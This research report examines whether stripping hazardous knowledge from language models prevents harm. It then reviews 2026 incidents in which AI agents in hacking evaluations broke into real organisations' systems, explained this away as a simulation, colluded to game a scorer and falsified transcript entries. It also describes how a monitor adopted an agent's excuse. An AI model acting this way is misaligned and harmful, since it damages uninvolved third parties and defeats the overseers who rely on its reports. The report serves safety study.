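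Some language models send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a newer method that adds experts to such a model, moves hazardous knowledge into them and deletes them before public release. In the paper's tests, the method removed as much of this knowledge as the best of nine unlearning methods, and it was the only one whose effect survived later fine-tuning. Developers could also keep the complete model for people they trust, such as researchers who study how to detect a hazard.

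### When the user supplies the missing fact

A language model can use facts in the user's request as well as those it learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries, but when the prompt included the right summary, they did well, much like the unfiltered model.

Models with circuit breaking mostly failed these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because the method also disrupts how a model processes the subject. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the summaries.

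This is a serious weakness for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find the documents could read them without the model's help. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a project that requires somebody to work out how hundreds of facts fit together, which a capable model might do.

They see an advantage in this for companies that keep control of their models. Such a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. The model would lack the knowledge by default, and someone would decide case by case when to give it access.

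Supplying a fact should also restore the ability to avoid harm. If a request for a cleaning guide includes a warning about mixing bleach and ammonia, a model that had never read about the resulting gas can leave the mixture out. But the person asking for the guide may not know that a warning is missing, whereas an attacker knows which fact he is looking for.

### Recognising and refusing without the knowledge

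Rathi and Radford come close to measuring both halves of the claim in the same models, because they also tested whether models without medical knowledge can recognise medical topics and refuse to discuss them.

The test of recognition was a simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from other tokens. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. So the filtered models carried the information that a text was medical, though they wouldn't necessarily point it out by themselves.

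To test refusal, the largest models were trained to refuse common health questions and answer everything else, then tested on new questions. The model with the stricter token filter refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

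A language model can get better at refusing medical questions when medical text is filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to detect that it never trained on medical words. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava because the lava looked different from any ground in the training maps.

This kind of recognition is coarse. Rathi and Radford found that, with the filtered models, the classifier was poor at distinguishing texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the missing subject. A model without toxicology could probably learn to refuse every question about poisons, but it would have trouble distinguishing a poisoner's question from that of a parent whose child has swallowed something.

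Studies of toxic language (insults, slurs and similar abuse) found a different pattern. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that developers may have to choose between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that produces less of it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers then try to correct the model.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. Models trained on more of it were better at detecting toxic statements.

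The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was a written instruction to be respectful. In another, called steering, they identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushed the model away from that pattern as it wrote. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of test prompts. The last column gives the model's prediction error on ordinary text, which rises when a correction damages the model's general ability.

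| Training text | Correction | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Instruction | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

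Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. When both models were given the same instruction, it was less toxic. It was also less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with medium steering, and it lost less of its general ability.

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, so a correction can target it without disturbing much else. But the steered models became more toxic again when 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data. The benefit was also modest against automatically generated attacks. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained partly on 4chan text. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

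*Safety Pretraining* (2025) tried to keep the ideas and change how the training text presents them. One of its instructions has a language model rewrite harmful text as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is sensitive. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both this project and Li and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training.

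### Facts and habits

Removing medical text made refusal easier, while removing toxic text made models harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A model needs precise facts to describe how to culture a particular virus, and filtering can remove those facts because they come from a small number of documents. It needs no rare facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and it can put an insult together from words it learned from harmless text.

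Rathi and Radford's explanation fits this. A model trained without medical text can treat medical words as a sign of something new, but the words in an abusive sentence are mostly familiar. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) likewise argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic behaviour are separate problems, because models represent the two differently. All of this is still a hypothesis, and the studies behind it used small models and different tests.

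The claim that an AI system can neither exploit nor avoid a consequence it doesn't know about, if it is right, applies best to facts. A model without the relevant facts about a virus can neither help a user exploit them nor warn anyone about them. Writing abusive text doesn't depend on such facts, and a model trained on clean text is less practised at it but can still do it. The model's weaker concept of toxicity may then make abuse harder for it to avoid.

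### Removing the ability but keeping the understanding

Developers might also try to remove a model's ability to produce harmful text without changing its understanding. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for weights that help produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. They changed at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in the smallest model.

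The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get around their refusals. They could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong with them. The weights that mattered for each of these abilities hardly overlapped.

In this report's terms, the altered model is closer to unable to act than to ignorant. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests most of the knowledge had survived. The change also had side effects, such as more refusals of harmless questions about money. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same technique on factual knowledge, they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities in the same way.

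Safeguards that last longer tend to leave the model able to do less. Orgad and colleagues' models kept the understanding they would need to avoid harm, but someone with a few harmful examples could undo most of the change. Filtering lasts longer because it leaves less knowledge to recover, but this also gives the model less to draw on when it needs to warn someone.

### Harm that nobody asked for

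Most of these studies test how a model responds to a harmful request. They provide much less evidence about a model that receives a harmless request and does damage because of something it doesn't know. The best evidence on this comes from Rathi and Radford's tests with ordinary health questions, which they ran before training the models to refuse.

The models without medical knowledge usually answered anyway. Another AI system graded the answers and rated those from the token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer claimed that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Many were obvious nonsense, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. Others were mostly fluent but entirely wrong, such as one telling a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

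Rathi and Radford graded correctness and did not measure harm, but an ignorant model could plausibly hurt someone by giving bad medical advice. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the model would lack the knowledge to catch its mistake. Refusal training would prevent many such answers, but it would also leave the user without medical help.

Removing toxic language again had a different effect. In Li and colleagues' tests, the uncorrected model trained on clean text produced less abuse. Nobody had asked either model for abuse, though some of the passages they had to continue were toxic. So ignorance can reduce unprompted harm when the harm consists of repeating what the removed text contained, but it increases harm when the model needed that text to know what to watch out for.

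Chen and colleagues suggest filtering training data to remove research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people, sabotage work or exploit their rewards, along with texts that encourage such behaviour. This might make a model both less able to do these things and less inclined to try, but they have not tested it.

A model trained this way would have fewer strategies and examples to copy. But trial-and-error training could still reward an exploit the model had never read about, as it did with the evolved circuits. The model would also know less about what to look for if developers asked it to check another system's work for sabotage.

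## Agents that misjudged what their actions would reach

In 2026, AI agents working on cybersecurity exercises got into the computers of real organisations that had nothing to do with the exercises. These incidents provide evidence of harm to people whom no request had mentioned, which studies of filtered models mostly lack. They also show how hard it can be to tell why an agent did harm. The agent may not have known about the effect, it may have had a false belief, such as that a company's server was part of the exercise, or it may have known about the effect and continued anyway.

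A false belief, like ignorance, can stop an agent's attitude to harm from affecting what it does. An agent that mistakes a real server for a fake one expects no harm from attacking it, whether it wants to cause harm or avoid it. But an agent with a false belief often has the evidence to correct it, and may have a motive to keep believing it.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. The prompt also did not limit where the model could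 look. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

| Model | What it took its targets to be | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user records and deleted a user's account | Lost access |
| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Ran out of time |
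| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one outside system | Recognised a real company's name |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | Used up its token budget |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four it recognised at some point that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

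In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the models' false beliefs and thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. It withdrew this judgement in September after a longer analysis. Anthropic had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and it now thought their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It also called the models reckless, but found no sign that they had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

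### Effects that the agents did not foresee

In the clearest case of ignorance, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the exercise impossible. It had every reason to avoid this but evidently didn't foresee it. It then tried to give up, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times during the run, but it also searched other people's machines for the flag.

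Mythos 5 meant its package for one fictional company. It published the package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. Mythos 5 later entered the database of a company it had not known existed, so it could not have targeted or deliberately avoided that company.

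The model was ignorant only of who would be hit. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack on real systems, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was not real. When one company's scanner leaked its login details, Mythos 5 used them, on the theory that the scanners were scripted actors. By then it knew enough about the company to exploit it, but this knowledge did not make it more careful.

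### Supplying the missing fact

Anthropic's researchers tried something close to the rough test for ignorance, which is to give an agent the fact it lacks. They restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, edited what the models had just seen or thought, and counted how often the models carried on.

| Model | What the researchers added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
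|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | A statement, in its own reasoning, that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
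| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it had reached the public internet | about 45% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For Opus 4.7, carrying on includes just reading public pages. For the internal research model, it means failing to back off within ten turns. The last row counts only the route that Mythos 5 had planned to use, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

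The internal research model comes closest to having made an honest mistake. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while searching for it. The model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. Its reasoning was still slanted. It took only 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% did.

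The model's decision to stop was also partly luck. When the researchers replayed the moment when it recognised the real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when the company name was made up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 130 actions for the chance that it had stopped to pass 50%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

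Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, which explains why further proof made no difference. It also said it was authorised to be there 75% of the time, apparently because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. But when they asked who had given the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted that it had none. In one reply it listed the deleted account among the things it shouldn't have done. It already had what it needed to reach this conclusion, but it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

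Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead just as often, which suggests indifference, but a plain statement that it had reached the public internet did turn it away from the registry, so the belief had some influence.

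One reading is that the model cared about real harm, but too little to act on a mere possibility. An agent that minds the harm 50 times as much as it values the flag should stop whenever it thinks the chance of real harm is above 2%. In one conversation, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most, though it had learned nothing new. When researchers asked the same question in other conversations where it had admitted that harm was possible, it took the admission back 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

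The claim that an agent can't act on what it doesn't know takes the agent's beliefs as given and derives its choices from them. But Mythos 5's choice seems to have shaped its beliefs. It partly caused its own ignorance, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's doctor who never read the warning on the drug. This kind of ignorance doesn't give anyone the usual protection, because the agent keeps the knowledge that helps with the task and explains away the knowledge that would make it stop.

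A model's tendency to continue what it is already doing may contribute. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

### Agents that knew

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew whom they were attacking. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

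The agents were closer to indifferent than ignorant, in the terms used for the plant controller. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents did have a false belief about the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have just handed in the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

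Knowing a fact about their own score would therefore probably have prevented the attack by removing the agents' reason for it, though it wouldn't have made them more careful. This gap in the agents' world model gave them a motive for harm, whereas people who favour narrow knowledge expect such gaps to remove opportunities for it.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack to see whether its own models would repeat it. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating, and it repeated the attack in 38% of runs. All the models faced the same scenario, so the difference seems to come from what training had made them willing to do. The simulation was much easier than the real attack, though, and did not include the hundreds of other agents that were active alongside OpenAI's.

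### Taking the real world for a test

METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is being evaluated. A model without this ability can't deliberately behave better during a test. This helps its evaluators, who see its usual behaviour, at least if the test resembles real use. But the model also can't take more care when the stakes are real, so it has to either treat every test as if somebody might get hurt or treat real people as part of a test.

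In Anthropic's incidents, believing that the surroundings were simulated made models more likely to act harmfully, whereas people usually worry that a model will recognise a test and hide its bad behaviour. The company later built new exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model had written that its surroundings were fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors.

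The models were right that these exercises were simulations. Whether the newer models would be harmless outside simulations depends on how often they would mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Suppose a model does severe harm in 30% of the situations it believes are simulated and in none it believes are real. If it mistakes 1% of 10,000 real situations of this kind for simulations, it does severe harm 30 times.

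The available error rates are much higher than 1%, though they come from deliberately confusing cases. Anthropic cut off the transcripts of the Mythos 5 and internal research model incidents just before key decisions and asked nine models whether the systems in them were real. Mythos 5.1 did best, correctly answering yes about 65% and 79% of the time on the two sets of transcripts. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 answered yes at most about 22% of the time. The models were mostly reading another model's transcript, and might judge their own situation differently.

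Training may have taught these agents to assume that their situation isn't real. Many training environments are simulations, so that guess is usually correct there, and Anthropic suspects that its models fall back on it when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, justifying this by saying it was "a sandbox anyway". Such excuses became rarer as training went on, which is evidence against the rewards having directly taught them.

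Anthropic had also prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. The released model averaged about 4.1 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while an experimental version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8. This kind of training doesn't rely on the model recognising a test, so if stopping becomes a habit, it can protect real people whom the model mistakes for part of a test.

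Getting better at recognising whether a situation is real would help a careful model in the real world, but it makes tests less informative. Evaluators can't use real victims, so they need an imitation convincing enough that the model believes its victims are real. Anthropic says this is difficult to build. If a model sees through the imitation, its harmful actions may be reasonable because nobody is really affected, and it may be behaving well only because it knows it is being tested.

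### What a model's own words can establish

Most of the evidence about what these agents knew comes from the reasoning they wrote while they worked. That reasoning deserves more trust when it counts against the agent. If an agent writes that an attack is wrong and then joins in, it has at least shown that it could represent that fact, so METR's finding about OpenAI's agents is fairly strong. Anthropic's first account of Mythos 5 is rather weak, because an agent that writes that its surroundings are simulated may believe it or may be making an excuse to continue.

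Asking the model afterwards is of limited help because its answers vary with the timing and wording of the question. Anthropic's researchers stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the package appeared. Late in the run, it jumped back to about 40% just after the record of earlier events was condensed to save space. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

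A model's behavior can also differ from its answers about what it would do. The researchers asked the internal research model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. This may mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tools can produce false translations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Replays with edited evidence are useful here because they don't depend on the model's honesty or on reading its internal activity. They show what a model would do with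 different information, but they can't establish what it believed the first time. They also begin in the middle of a long attack, so some of the bad behaviour may be a continuation of what the model was already doing.

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined from OpenAI's agents contained falsified entries, which showed the agent running one command when it had run another. The falsified entries it noticed were small tests in preparation for fooling the scorer. METR doesn't rule out more careful forgeries, which would have been harder to spot. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They also couldn't question the main model involved. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would also look for the cause in training, could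 take weeks or months.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it took the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that no one was at risk. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. On the internal research model's transcript, the reasoning helped instead. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results, and it caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning.
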